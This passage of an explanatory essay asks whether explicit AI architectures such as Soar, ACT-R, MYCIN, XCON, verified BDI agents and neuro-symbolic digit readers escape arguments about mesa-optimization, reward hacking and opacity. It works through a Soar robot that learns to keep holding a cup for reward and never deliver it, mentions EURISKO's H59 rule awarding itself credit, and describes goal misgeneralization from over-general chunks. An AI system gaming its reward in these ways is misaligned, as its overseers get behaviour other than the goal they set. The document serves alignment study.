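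The effect of recalled memories is more worrying than the incompetence of a gripper that bumps into a block, because it can separate an agent's behaviour from its stated goal. Soar's long-term memory for facts can hold goals and instructions. The manual suggests that an agent learning from instruction should recall the instruction directly into the substate, so that the resulting chunk will not depend on it. Otherwise the agent would need the same instruction every time. The manual also warns that this makes over-general chunks very easy to learn, and advises programmers to add tests for the relevant circumstances.

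Suppose a household robot has the stored instruction "put mugs in the dishwasher". It recalls the instruction, works out what to do and learns a chunk for collecting mugs. Its owner then changes the instruction to "leave mugs on the desk". Because the chunk does not test the instruction, the robot may go on skilfully collecting mugs. This is very close to goal misgeneralization. It also shows the limits of inspecting an agent's goals, since anyone who read the new instruction in memory would expect the robot to leave the mugs alone. The cause is in the robot's rules, where it is still readable and easy to delete.

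### A proxy reward, learned faithfully

Soar can also learn by reinforcement, which adjusts the numeric preferences according to the rewards that follow. Soar leaves this off by default too. When it is on, each value moves part of the way towards what the agent has just experienced. Soar's *Reinforcement Learning* gives the standard update, which can be written as

new Q = Q + α(r + γQ′ − Q)

Here Q is the current value of an operator in a given situation, r is the reward that followed, and Q′ is the value of the operator the agent selected next. The discount rate γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and the learning rate α sets the size of the change. Suppose an operator has a value of 0.2, the reward is 1 and the next operator has a value of 0.5. With Soar's default settings of γ = 0.9 and α = 0.3, the new value is 0.2 + 0.3 × (1 + 0.45 − 0.2) = 0.575. If several rules contributed to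 the old value, Soar divides the change equally among them.

The formula takes the reward as an input, and in Soar the reward usually comes from rules that a programmer wrote. Laird gives the simple example of a rule that creates a positive reward when a robot picks up an object. Suppose the programmer wants the robot to carry a cup to a table. Delivery earns a reward of 5 and ends the task. A rule also adds a reward of 1 while the robot is holding the cup, which the programmer thinks of as a small bonus for picking it up.

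Soar, however, adds up whatever rewards are in working memory at every decision and keeps no record of which it has already counted. The robot therefore receives another reward of 1 for each cycle in which it stands still with the cup. If waiting starts with a value of 0 and the robot keeps waiting, the value rises to 0.3, then 0.591, and approaches 10. At the 23rd update it passes 5, the value of delivering the cup, and from then on the robot prefers waiting to delivering.

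Both premises of the reward hacking argument are true of this robot. The evaluator scores waiting above delivering, and the robot can discover this by trial and error. The learning mechanism works correctly, and every number involved can be inspected.

Soar does offer a good defence. It uses numeric preferences only when the other preferences leave a choice open, so a programmer can add a rule that delivering is better than waiting, and no learned value will override it. Laird similarly argues that a robot with explicit rules against collisions doesn't need to learn from crashes. The agent can also choose only among operators that its rules propose, which limits the strange things it can do. But a programmer who had foreseen the problem with the cup would probably have fixed the reward instead.

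A rule in Soar could not award itself credit the way EURISKO's H59 did. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, describes a "wall" between the data an agent reasons with and the statistics the architecture keeps about that data. An agent's rules can neither read nor directly change the learned values of other rules. The wall does not protect the reward itself, because any rule that writes a number in the right format to the right place in working memory creates a reward. Programmers can attach a label identifying a reward's source, but the learning mechanism ignores it.

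ACT-R, the other long-running architecture, has a similar wall and a simpler update. Each rule has a utility U, which changes according to

new U = U + α(R − U)

where R is the reward minus the time since the rule fired. Suppose two rules have a utility of 5, a reward of 10 arrives and α is 0.2. A rule that fired one second earlier rises to 5.8, and one that fired three seconds earlier rises to 5.4. The update applies to every rule that has fired since the last reward, whether or not it helped. A useless rule that tends to fire just before rewards will therefore gain as much as a useful one with the same timing. That is a milder version of EURISKO's free-rider problem, since the useless rule benefits from luck and has no means of adding itself to the record.

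ACT-R introduces new rules more gradually than Soar does. It combines pairs of rules that fire in sequence, but it gives the combined rule a low utility at first, and it usually has to form the same combination repeatedly before the new rule displaces the originals. In Soar, a chunk takes effect as soon as the agent learns it, even if the chunk is wrong.

### Learned rules that slow the agent or hide a better plan

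Chunking is meant to save time, but it can slow an agent down. Tambe and colleagues measured eight tasks before and after learning. Chunks greatly reduced the number of actions the agent's rules had to perform in all eight, but the total time spent matching rules to the situation went up in four. In the worst case, a magic-square puzzle, five new rules made the agent four times slower because it needed 6.6 times fewer actions but each took about 25 times as long.

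In their example, an agent travels between two points four steps apart on a grid where every point links to its four neighbours. It learns a chunk that applies whenever some path of four links leads to the destination. To check whether the chunk applies, Soar must follow every path of that length, which produces 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 partial matches. The original reasoning needed only four per step. The agent's knowledge of which direction is promising cannot help, because matching happens below the level at which the agent reasons.

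These four tasks were the only such cases found among several dozen in the history of the project. To remedy the problem, Tambe and colleagues restricted how programmers describe a task. If the links are labelled up, down, left and right, a chunk describes one particular route and needs only four partial matches. With this kind of description, learning cut the running time of the magic-square task from 12.6 seconds to 2.7. Previously, learning had raised it from 13.9 seconds to 18.7. However, each rule covers less, and in their grid experiment the agent needed 142 chunks to cover what 17 had covered before.

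Whether an agent learns many narrow rules or a few broad ones affects how well people can check what it has learned. Soar's later redesign moved toward fewer, broader rules. According to Soar's manual, an arithmetic agent that had learned 1,263 rules under version 9.4 learned just 8 under version 9.6. Eight rules are much easier to review, but a missing condition in one of them would affect many more situations.

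The number of rules can also get very large. The biggest hand-built Soar systems simulated military pilots, and one of them, TacAir-Soar, has more than 8,000 rules. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* describes a modified form of chunking whose rules provably take no more computation to match than the reasoning they replace. It also cites work in which systems learned over a million rules. People can inspect any individual rule in a system that large, but they will never read them all.

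Learned rules can also make behaviour worse without visible failure. *On Masking Effect* (Tambe and Rosenbloom, 1993) describes a simulated robot that had to reach a destination while another robot hunted it. When the hunter came into view, the first robot planned a route to a hiding place behind a wall, and Soar stored the plan as chunks. Later, in a similar position, the chunks sent the robot to the corresponding hiding place even though there was a closer one. Without the chunks, it would have planned again and found the closer one.

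Nothing prompted the robot to correct this. Methods for repairing bad rules usually run only after a failure, and the robot did hide successfully, though it took longer. EURISKO similarly failed to detect the problem with H59.

Tambe and Rosenbloom considered giving each chunk a full list of the situations in which its plan would be poor, but a long route allowed too many possible positions of the hunter to work through. Instead, they had the robot check a chunk's plan when it was about to use it. The robot first does a quick test for relevant changes, such as whether it now knows where the hunter is. If something has changed, it simulates the old plan in the current situation and replans only if the simulation goes badly. On the longest route they tested, planning from scratch took 340 simulation cycles, while confirming that an old plan was still good took 30. If the old plan turned out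 to be bad, the check added only 11 cycles.

These experiments took place in one small simulated world, so they provide little evidence of how often masking occurs. They do show that an agent with an unchanged, readable goal can serve it less well after learning. The robot has stopped using knowledge that it still has. None of the three arguments quite covers this, because the robot has no rival objective or flawed reward to exploit, and its rules can be read.

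### Adding a neural network

The learning described so far produces readable rules or single numbers attached to them. Clarion, an architecture developed by the cognitive scientist Ron Sun, has an upper level of explicit rules and a lower level that is a neural network. The network learns which actions bring rewards in which situations. When an action it chooses succeeds, Clarion can extract a rule from that action for the upper level, then broaden or narrow the rule as more results come in. Both levels can influence what the agent does.

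This changes the answer on opacity, because a rule in Clarion's upper level may summarize something the network had already learned, and deleting the rule may leave the habit in place. The network's weights are unreadable, as in other neural networks. The first premise of the mesa-optimization argument also now holds, because training selects among possible networks by their performance. The second premise remains doubtful, because a small network that turns a description of the situation directly into a value for each action has little room for a search of its own.

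More recently, Laird and other Soar researchers have connected Soar agents to language models, partly because common sense is also on Laird's list of capabilities that Soar lacks. A robot tidying a kitchen can ask a language model what to do with a dirty plate, then check whether it can interpret the answer, see the objects mentioned and perform the actions. A person can confirm or reject the suggestion before the robot adopts it. Soar's explicit machinery can filter out suggestions that make no sense in the actual kitchen, but it checks only whether a goal is feasible and leaves the person to judge whether the goal is good. The goal can be read in working memory like any other, but the process that produced the suggestion is hidden in the language model's weights.

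## MYCIN and XCON: what people could and could not read in expert systems

MYCIN and XCON were expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists to a narrow task. MYCIN, built at Stanford in the 1970s, questioned a doctor about a patient's infection and recommended drugs. XCON checked customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer, and worked out how the parts should fit together. Both were production systems, meaning they were made of production rules. Soar grew out of the same technology, but MYCIN and XCON were not full agents.

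People wrote all the rules in MYCIN and XCON, and neither program learned, so training could not have given either one a goal of its own. The programs are useful for testing the opacity argument because, if readable rules are enough to defeat it, the argument should fail for both of them.

### How MYCIN explained itself

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It looked for rules that could settle the question, tried to establish whether their conditions held, and asked the doctor for facts it could not infer. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) describes how MYCIN recorded every goal it pursued and every rule it tried, so that it could answer questions about them.

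In one example, MYCIN displays a question about whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN prints the rule it is trying to apply. It has already established how the organism reacts to a stain, that the organism is rod-shaped, and that it can grow with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, these facts are strong evidence that the organism belongs to the family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. The doctor types WHY again, and MYCIN prints the rule that uses the family to identify the organism. The doctor then asks HOW the program established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, and it cites Rule 27. When the doctor asks the same about the stain result, it prints "You said so".

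MYCIN's explanations were reliable because it built them from the rules it had run. It translated each rule into English using templates for about 60 basic functions, so nobody had to write a separate explanation that might not match the rule. This largely removes the worry that an agent's readable text is not what drives its behaviour. The exception was the procedure for choosing which rule to try, because MYCIN could not read that code. Programmers instead built their knowledge of the procedure into the explanation program, which could in principle have stopped matching the code.

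WHY also had a narrow meaning. Clancey (1982) points out in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that it asked only which rule needed the answer and what that rule would conclude. MYCIN could not explain why anyone should believe the rule. Clancey saw how much this mattered while building GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. Students needed to know the reasons for the rules and how to approach a case, and GUIDON could not get either from MYCIN.

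### What the alcoholism rule leaves out

MYCIN's Rule 535 applies if:

1. the infection that requires therapy is meningitis,
2. only circumstantial evidence is available,
3. the meningitis is bacterial,
4. the patient is over 17, and
5. the patient is an alcoholic.

It concludes that the cause might be *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2). The numbers give the strength of the evidence on a scale from −1 to 1.

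Only the condition about alcoholism is evidence for these particular organisms, though the rule lists all five conditions in the same way. The conditions about meningitis and bacteria also control the order of the investigation, because MYCIN works through a rule's conditions from top to bottom. To check for meningitis, it tries every rule that bears on what infection the patient has before it considers whether the meningitis is bacterial. MYCIN therefore narrows its diagnosis from the general to the specific, which is a sensible strategy. No rule states this strategy, or even that *E. coli* is a bacterium. The strategy is implicit in the order of the conditions in this rule and about 40 similar ones.

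The age condition is there to stop MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. If it were swapped with the alcoholism condition, the rule would be logically the same, but MYCIN could ask about alcoholism before checking the patient's age.

But some of the ordering is arbitrary. MYCIN tries the rules for a given goal in numerical order, so it may ask about alcoholism before steroids only because the steroids rule, number 543, comes later. A reader cannot tell from the rules which orderings are deliberate.

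Rule 535 also omits the medical reasoning, which is that alcoholism makes it easier for organisms from the mouth and throat to reach the lungs and weakens the body's defences. Someone who doesn't know the reason for a rule will find it hard to judge when to make an exception. Clancey's simplest example is MYCIN's rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN contained the prohibition but not the reason for it, which is that the drug is deposited in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor who knows this might still prescribe it to a child with a life-threatening infection, because the infection is the greater danger.

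Clancey found that physicians very often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct, or came up with reasons slowly and tentatively. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) later described such explanations as rationales constructed after the fact, which help people interpret and improve a rule but don't prove it right.

Even the words in a rule could mislead readers. MYCIN's term "significance" gradually came to cover both evidence of infection and cultures free from contamination. The program could still perform correctly, but readers could no longer be sure what a rule about "significant disease" meant.

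Clancey responded with NEOMYCIN, a new version that kept medical knowledge separate from strategy. Working out the purpose of the old rules took many hours of consultation with the people who had written them. One of NEOMYCIN's general rules was to pursue the unusual causes of a disease if there were any, and a separate classification listed those causes. The new version still left some strategy implicit in the order of its general rules.

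### How XCON grew

John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, developed XCON under the name R1. DEC let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most of its systems were one of a kind, and many orders lacked an essential part. McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes a first prototype that had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. McDermott guessed that it contained half the knowledge it needed, but the number of rules tripled within five months, mainly to handle special cases.

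Polit's *R1 And Beyond* adds a count from inside DEC, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives the largest figure.

| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | About 250 | Prototype |
| September 1979 | About 750 | Ready for testing at DEC |
| June 1980 | About 500 | After a complete rewrite |
| December 1980 | About 850 | New abilities and corrections added |
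| About 1981 | About 1,000 | DEC takes over maintenance |
| 1983 | 2,500 | Configures all VAX-11 computers made in the United States |
| 1987 | 6,200 | DEC is writing a successor |

Soloway and colleagues add that about half of the 6,200 rules changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. Wright (1993) cites a similar estimate from DEC that 40–50% of the program's product knowledge changed annually. Anyone who had read and understood the whole program would have needed to keep rereading it as the rules changed.

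### How the rules interacted

Rules in a production system interact only through working memory and don't call one another. This makes it easy to add a rule, but Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, warn that even for simple tasks the system's overall behaviour "may not be at all evident" from reading the rules.

They illustrate this with a program that adds two digits. An ordinary program first sets a running total to one of the numbers, then adds 1 to it as many times as necessary. A reader knows that the first step happens only once because it comes at the beginning. The rule-based version has no such beginning, so it needs a rule that creates a running total if a number is present and no total exists yet. A reader has to study the other rules to see that this will happen only once.

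In XCON, adding a rule could also change when an existing rule fired. When several rules matched, the program preferred a rule that matched all the same facts as another plus some extra ones. Suppose one rule puts a circuit board in a slot whenever a board is waiting and a slot is free. An engineer then adds a rule that looks for space on a connector panel for boards that also need it. For those boards, the new rule now fires first, and the old rule no longer fires where it used to. Someone reading the old rule could not tell this from its text, which has not changed.

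According to McDermott, a typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each. If every combination were possible, the number of routes would have 478 digits. The real problem was much more manageable because McDermott grouped the rules by subtask, it often made no difference which matching rule fired, and the program rarely had to undo a step. But the grouping also meant that each rule could omit some conditions about the current state of the job, so, as in MYCIN, part of what made a rule correct was not written in the rule.

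DEC's early experience shows how hard it was to foresee the program's mistakes. In late 1979, six experts examined its output for 50 recent orders, spending eight hours on the first and about an hour on most of the others. They found 12 mistakes, all easily fixed, and people at DEC expected the program to get at least 90% of orders right soon. Between May and December 1980, however, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. Some were false alarms, data errors or typing mistakes, but about two-fifths of the problems came from wrong or missing rules. This suggests the rules were at fault in roughly one order in six. McDermott's explanation is that the program had processed only a tiny fraction of possible orders.

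### Two attempts to make it readable again

McDermott found that adding rules piecemeal tended to make the program "convoluted" and harder for maintainers to understand, so four people rewrote it in 1980 in a new version of its programming language. They dropped about 100 rules that checked whether a subtask was finished, which had turned out to be unnecessary. They removed another 150 or so by eliminating redundancy, finding generalisations and simplifying the program's methods. The new version had a third fewer rules and could do more. McDermott was surprised by how much smaller it was, and predicted that it would need rewriting again.

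That prediction came true. Soloway and colleagues report that by 1987 XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming increasingly difficult to change. DEC developed a new rule-based language, RIME, and began writing a successor to XCON in it. In *RIME*, Bachant (1988) describes the language as a programming methodology that helps engineers design and develop an expert system, and as groundwork for a tool that might one day gather knowledge from experts automatically. Bachant also notes that XCON worked well in daily use, but that people's understanding of its task still seemed incomplete when they considered building such a tool.

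Soloway and colleagues studied RIME's potential to make maintenance easier, so their study is only weak evidence that the redesign solved the problem. But DEC took the difficulty seriously enough to create a new language, even though the old program was already written entirely in rules that people could read.

### Readable rules, unpredictable programs

These programs largely avoided two of the three forms of opacity, unreadable representations and misleading text. They still had the third, especially XCON, because it was hard to work out what many readable parts would do together. A program with 250 rules has about 31,000 pairs of rules that might affect each other, while one with 6,200 has about 19 million. Most of these pairs never interact, but a maintainer has to know which ones do. For some agents, mathematical proof can cover cases that nobody could check one by one.

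I think this is a real limit on what readability can achieve, but it's less alarming than the opacity argument might suggest. Opacity matters for alignment because it could hide an unwanted goal, and nothing in XCON was producing one. When its rules interacted badly, it configured a computer incorrectly. People had written the rules to do a job and had corrected them when they failed, so there was no reason to expect the errors to favor any particular outcome. A large rule base is more worrying if the program adds its own rules and selects them by score, as EURISKO did.

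The strongest evidence in favour of readable rules is that people could easily repair them. If MYCIN reached a bad conclusion, a user could ask HOW, trace the reasoning to a particular rule and get someone to correct it. During XCON's tests, McDermott fixed the faulty rules after each batch of ten orders, and the program then reran the failed orders. Two extensions to XCON also left its existing rules almost untouched. About 50 new rules let the program handle incomplete orders without adding parts, and another 100 or so let it follow a customer's special requirements.

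This still took skill. DEC's maintainers needed about three months to become proficient in the programming language, and Polit describes a later training programme with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. But when a neural network of any size gave a wrong answer, engineers at the time could only retrain it. They couldn't trace the mistake to a readable rule and change it.

Interpretability research, which studies how neural networks work internally, has since narrowed this gap. Researchers can now find patterns of activity in a language model that correspond to recognisable concepts, strengthen or suppress them to see whether the output changes, and trace some of the steps behind a particular answer. But MYCIN could list every rule it had used because it recorded them as it ran, while researchers have to reconstruct a language model's steps by experiment and usually leave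 much of the computation unexplained.

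## Belief-desire-intention agents whose decisions can be checked by proof

XCON's maintainers could read every rule but could not foresee what thousands of rules would do together. If a program is small enough, a computer can determine everything it can do by going through all its possible runs. Researchers have done this for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents that control satellites, unmanned aircraft and cars, mostly in simulation. If the three arguments fail for any explicit architecture, they should fail for these agents.

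### How a BDI agent chooses

The design's terms come from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who described people as planning agents. In a BDI program, a belief is a stored statement that may be false, such as "the brakes have failed". A desire is a long-term goal, and an intention is a goal the agent is actively pursuing.

*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes the usual cycle of a BDI agent. The agent receives sensor readings and revises its beliefs so that they don't contradict one another. It then generates possible goals, keeps a consistent set that it believes it can achieve, and carries out plans for them. In most BDI systems, the plans are fixed sequences of actions that the agent selects but does not compose.

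Each plan in Gwendolen, a BDI programming language, has a trigger, a guard and a body. In one cruise-control agent, the braking plan is triggered when the agent stops believing that the car in front is a safe distance away. The guard checks that the driver isn't already braking, and the body applies the brakes. A Soar agent can simulate several moves ahead when its rules don't settle a choice, but a typical BDI agent just looks for a plan whose trigger and guard match.

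### Checking every run

A model checker explores every possible run of a system and tests whether a stated property holds in all of them. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) applied a model checker called AJPF to BDI agents. AJPF runs the agent's actual code, whereas many model checkers examine a simplified description that may not match the program.

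The agent's inputs come from a world that nobody can model exactly. Dennis and colleagues therefore listed the beliefs that the sensors could produce and had the checker try their combinations each time the agent acted. For the cruise-control agent, these combinations included reports that the driver was braking and accelerating at once. The agent still never accelerated unless it believed the distance was safe.

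A very small agent shows what such a check proves. Suppose an aircraft's brakes fail on the runway and it has two plans. Turning left risks hitting the runway lights, and turning right risks hitting a person. The agent has one ethical ranking, which is that hitting a person is worse. Obstacles may block either route, so there are four possible situations. The property to check is

□(turn right → ¬B left is open)

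The box means "at every moment of every run", the arrow means "only if", ¬ means "not" and B means "the agent believes". The agent may turn right only if it does not believe that the left is open.

| Routes the agent believes are open | Agent that uses the ranking | Agent that takes the first plan on its list |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right | Turns left | Turns right, breaking the property |
| Left only | Turns left | Turns left |
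| Right only | Turns right | Turns right |
| Neither | Has no plan | Has no plan |

The faulty agent behaves correctly in three of the four situations, so a tester could easily miss the mistake, but the checker will find it because it tries all four. However, if a camera error makes the correct agent believe the person is on the other side of the runway, it will turn left into the person, and the property will still be true.

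### An aircraft and a satellite

The example simplifies one by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. Their aircraft agent normally follows plans that comply with the rules of the air. If those plans run out or fail, it asks a separate planner for more, and each new plan comes with a list of the ethical concerns it might violate. The agent compares the most serious violations first, then the next most serious. In the full version of the brake failure, it has three plans:

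- Turning left risks damage to the aircraft (rank 1) and the runway lights (rank 2).
- Turning right risks damage to the aircraft (rank 1) and a person (rank 3).
- Going straight on risks a collision with a manned aircraft (rank 4).

The agent turns left, because the worst risk on that route has the lowest rank.

The team ran its formal check on a different emergency, in which an intruder aircraft approaches head on. The rules require a right turn, but the intruder keeps approaching. The planner then generates three alternatives: a left turn, a return to base and an emergency landing. AJPF explored every order in which these plans might succeed or fail, and proved four properties, one for each ethical concern. Together, these properties establish that if the agent's chosen plan violates a concern, every untried alternative violates one at least as serious. Each proof covered 54 program states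 and took 21 to 25 seconds. The team reports no fault in this agent.

The satellite agent was a harder test because its programmers had not written it with verification in mind. It had to take up a position in a formation and switch a thruster to its second fuel line if the first one broke.

| What could go wrong | Property proved, assuming the satellite receives a usable route | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
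| Nothing | It eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 seconds |
| One thruster breaks, but switching fuel lines fixes it | It eventually believes it is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| Any of three thrusters breaks | It eventually believes it is holding its position or has a broken thruster | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

The first two properties also assume that carrying out the route brings the satellite to its position.

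The team had tested the agent in simulation, with a "gremlin" program that caused hardware failures, and on a physical test rig. Model checking still found situations that the agent's plans did not cover. In one, the agent had already abandoned a manoeuvre when it learned that another thruster had broken. In another, a thruster that it had repaired broke again. The programmers added plans for these cases.

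The times in the table show why the method works best on small agents. Ten yes-or-no inputs give 1,024 combinations each time the agent acts. When Dennis and colleagues tried to prove the stronger property with all three thrusters able to fail, the problem became too large to set up in a reasonable time.

### What the proof leaves out

Michael Fisher, who worked on all of these agents, summarised the main limit in a 2015 talk. He said that verifying the agent establishes "not what system does, but what it tries to do" and why.

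A search-and-rescue robot from the 2013 paper illustrates the difference. The checker proved that if the robot never believes it has seen a person, it will eventually believe it has visited all nine squares of a grid. To conclude that the robot will actually find someone, the researchers had to assume that its sensors and motors work and that the person stays still. A person who moves around might never be in the same square as the robot.

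Stating these assumptions openly lets engineers test each one or prove it separately. Other researchers had already proved that cars avoid collisions if they accelerate only at a certain calculated distance, and the check on the cruise-control agent showed that it respected that limit. Together, the two results imply that the car avoids collisions, but this still depends on the car measuring the distance correctly. A neural network that interprets camera images may also apply a symbol such as "safe" incorrectly.

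A proof that an agent always follows its ethical ranking can also succeed when the ranking is wrong. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, the printed program for the brake failure lists the four ranks in reverse, apparently by mistake, since the text describes the agent turning left. An agent using the reversed ranks would go straight towards the manned aircraft, and the proof would still succeed.

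Even with the right ranking, an agent can satisfy the property without choosing the best plan. Suppose the left turn has failed and a bug makes the aircraft attempt an emergency landing before it tries returning to base. All four properties still hold, because both plans risk a collision with another aircraft, which is the most serious concern. But the emergency landing also risks hitting objects on the ground and breaks a rule about low flying, so the agent should have returned to base. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always picks the best plan.

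Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a mistake of their own that was harder to see. They had given a smart home an ethical rule that a harmful effect must never be the means to a good one. Lighting the house had a value of −1 because it used electricity, and people being safe had a value of +10. When a fire broke out at night, people needed light to find their way out. The rule forbade the evacuation because the lighting was a slightly harmful means to a good end, even though the evacuation's total value was +9. The system's developers could not agree on how to fix this.

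Dennis and Fisher conclude that approval from the people affected is not enough, even when those people can read the rules. They recommend checking what the program does in specific scenarios, as well as whether it follows its ranking. For an aircraft making an emergency landing, they checked every combination of four possible sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would land on a public road only if no empty field was available. These checks catch mistakes in the ranking, but only in scenarios someone thought to include.

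The proof applies only to the program that the checker examined. If the agent later learns a new plan, someone has to run the check again. The aircraft agent partly avoids this by choosing among plans from a separate planner, but its choice is only as good as the planner's list of concerns. Dennis and Fisher suggest that an agent could store the ethical rules it learns as symbols and recheck them against standard scenarios while it operates, but they have not built such an agent.

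### Verification in 2025 and 2026

Many newer BDI agents learn. Agiollo and Omicini report that dozens of new frameworks combining BDI agents with machine learning appear every year, and some researchers propose using generative AI to manage an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. An agent can therefore be called a BDI agent without having the fixed plans that made the earlier proofs possible.

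One response is to restrict learning to the parts of a system where it is most useful. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a robot for nuclear sites that uses neural networks for narrow jobs such as recognising objects and leaves high-level decisions to a BDI agent. If an inspector asked why the robot can't go to a certain place, the agent would try out the instruction internally and report which safety rule stopped it.

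Engineers would still need to verify the neural networks. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) reports progress in checking trained networks in isolation, but turning those results into guarantees about a whole system remains an open problem. Another technique, shielding, provably keeps a learning agent within stated safety constraints during and after training, but it depends on a correct simplified model of the agent's surroundings, which is hard to produce. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* finds the clearest successes in closed factories and warehouses, where engineers can tightly limit what the system will encounter.

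*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) identifies a similar gap in earlier work on vision systems. One approach replaced the vision network with a simpler stand-in that a verifier could handle, but gave no formal guarantee linking the network's actual errors to the safety of the whole system. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that would build a checkable symbolic model of their surroundings as they learn. Researchers have demonstrated some of the components, but the complete agent is still a proposal.

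### Which premises hold

The mesa-optimization argument does not apply to the agents that Dennis, Fisher and their colleagues checked. People wrote the decision programs, so no training process could have selected one with a hidden objective. The argument could apply if a trained network selected the goals or plans instead.

The reward hacking argument applies only in part. The ethical ranking acts as an evaluator, and the smart home's rules rejected the best action available, so a flawed evaluator is a real possibility. But an agent that picks from three plans has very little chance to search for flaws, and its designers can check every choice it might make. A planner that generated thousands of plans would be more dangerous because it might find one whose harm nobody had listed as a concern.

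The opacity argument is weakest for these agents. People can read the program that the agent runs, and model checking can establish how the program's parts interact, which reading alone could not do for XCON. If the program is small and people have stated the right property, they can therefore know how the agent will decide in situations they have never observed.

To make an agent's decisions checkable by proof, designers give up much of what makes modern agents useful. They have to write the plans in advance, limit the inputs and repeat the check after every change. Farrell and colleagues warn that badly chosen restrictions can produce a system that is safe "only because it is no longer meaningfully autonomous". The satellite agent could do little more than take its place in a formation and switch fuel lines, yet one proof about it took well over an hour on a laptop of the time.

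## Neuro-symbolic digit readers: right answers from wrong concepts

A proof about a belief-desire-intention agent can hold even when the agent's beliefs are wrong. Neuro-symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules to symbols produced by a neural network, make it easy to study how such errors arise. The simplest ones read pairs of handwritten digits and compute a result such as their sum. Even though anyone can read its rules, such a system can get nearly every sum right while misreading nearly every digit.

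### How a digit reader learns

Suppose the system receives images of a 3 and a 5. The network assigns a probability to each possible reading of the two images, and a programmer has supplied the rule that the answer is the sum of the digits. DeepProbLog, one of the best-known systems of this kind, computes the probability that the answer is 8 by adding the probabilities of all the readings that sum to 8, including 3 and 5, 2 and 6, and 1 and 7.

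During training, the network usually gets the two images and the correct answer, but no labels for the individual digits. Training makes the correct answer more probable. Labelling every symbol in every image is expensive, and researchers have generally expected the rules to force the network to learn the right symbols. But a network that reads this pair as 2 and 6 is scored as fully correct, so only other examples can correct the mistake.

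### A swap that training cannot detect

In the exclusive-or task, each of two digits is 0 or 1, and the answer is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. The survey *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025, revised August 2026) describes a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

| True digits | Swapped reading | Exclusive-or: correct / system's answer | Sum: correct / system's answer |
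|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 |

All the exclusive-or answers are right, because two digits that differ still differ after the swap. More data would not help, since these four rows cover every case. Adding a second task that uses the same symbols does help. If the network must also supply digits to a rule that adds them, the system answers 2 for a pair of 0s, which gives training an error to correct.

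Researchers call this kind of mistake a reasoning shortcut, and they call the symbols that the network assigns concepts. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut by two conditions:

1. The network's concept probabilities earn the best score on the training answers that any setting of the network could earn.
2. Those probabilities do not match the true concepts behind the images.

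The first condition separates shortcuts from ordinary mistakes. An ordinary mistake costs the system some correct answers, so better training can ideally remove it.

The same paper shows how to count shortcuts. Let g stand for the true concepts in an input, α for a mapping from true concepts to the ones the network reports, and β for the rule that computes the answer. A mapping fits the training data if

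β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the data.

The correct mapping always passes this test, and any other mapping that passes is a shortcut. In the exclusive-or task, a network that processes both images together could replace each pair of digits with any pair that has the same answer. Two pairs have the answer 0, which allows 2 × 2 = 4 mappings, and the two pairs with the answer 1 allow another 4. Combining them gives 4 × 4 = 16 mappings, of which 15 are shortcuts. If the network must process each digit separately and in the same way, the only remaining shortcut is the full swap.

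The number of mappings that fit grows very quickly, because n readings that lead to the same answer multiply it by nⁿ. An exclusive-or task with three digits has four readings for each answer, so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 mappings fit. For a driving task the paper also studies, the number is 904 digits long.

### Correct sums from misread digits

Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of system to find out how often real systems learn shortcuts: DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and Semantic Loss. Logic Tensor Networks turns the rules into degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Semantic Loss uses the rules only as a penalty during training, and an extra neural layer produces the final answer.

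They first gave the systems every possible combination of digits and kept only the runs with near-perfect answers. On the three-digit exclusive-or task, every one of these runs had learned a shortcut. On addition, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog runs had, along with 82.9% for Semantic Loss and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks. When the researchers made the network process each digit separately, the share fell to zero in every case. On addition, such a network must read each digit correctly because the data include pairs of the same digit. If 3 + 3 must equal 6, the network has to read a 3 as a 3. In the three-digit task, reading every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 changes the answer, so that shortcut fails too.

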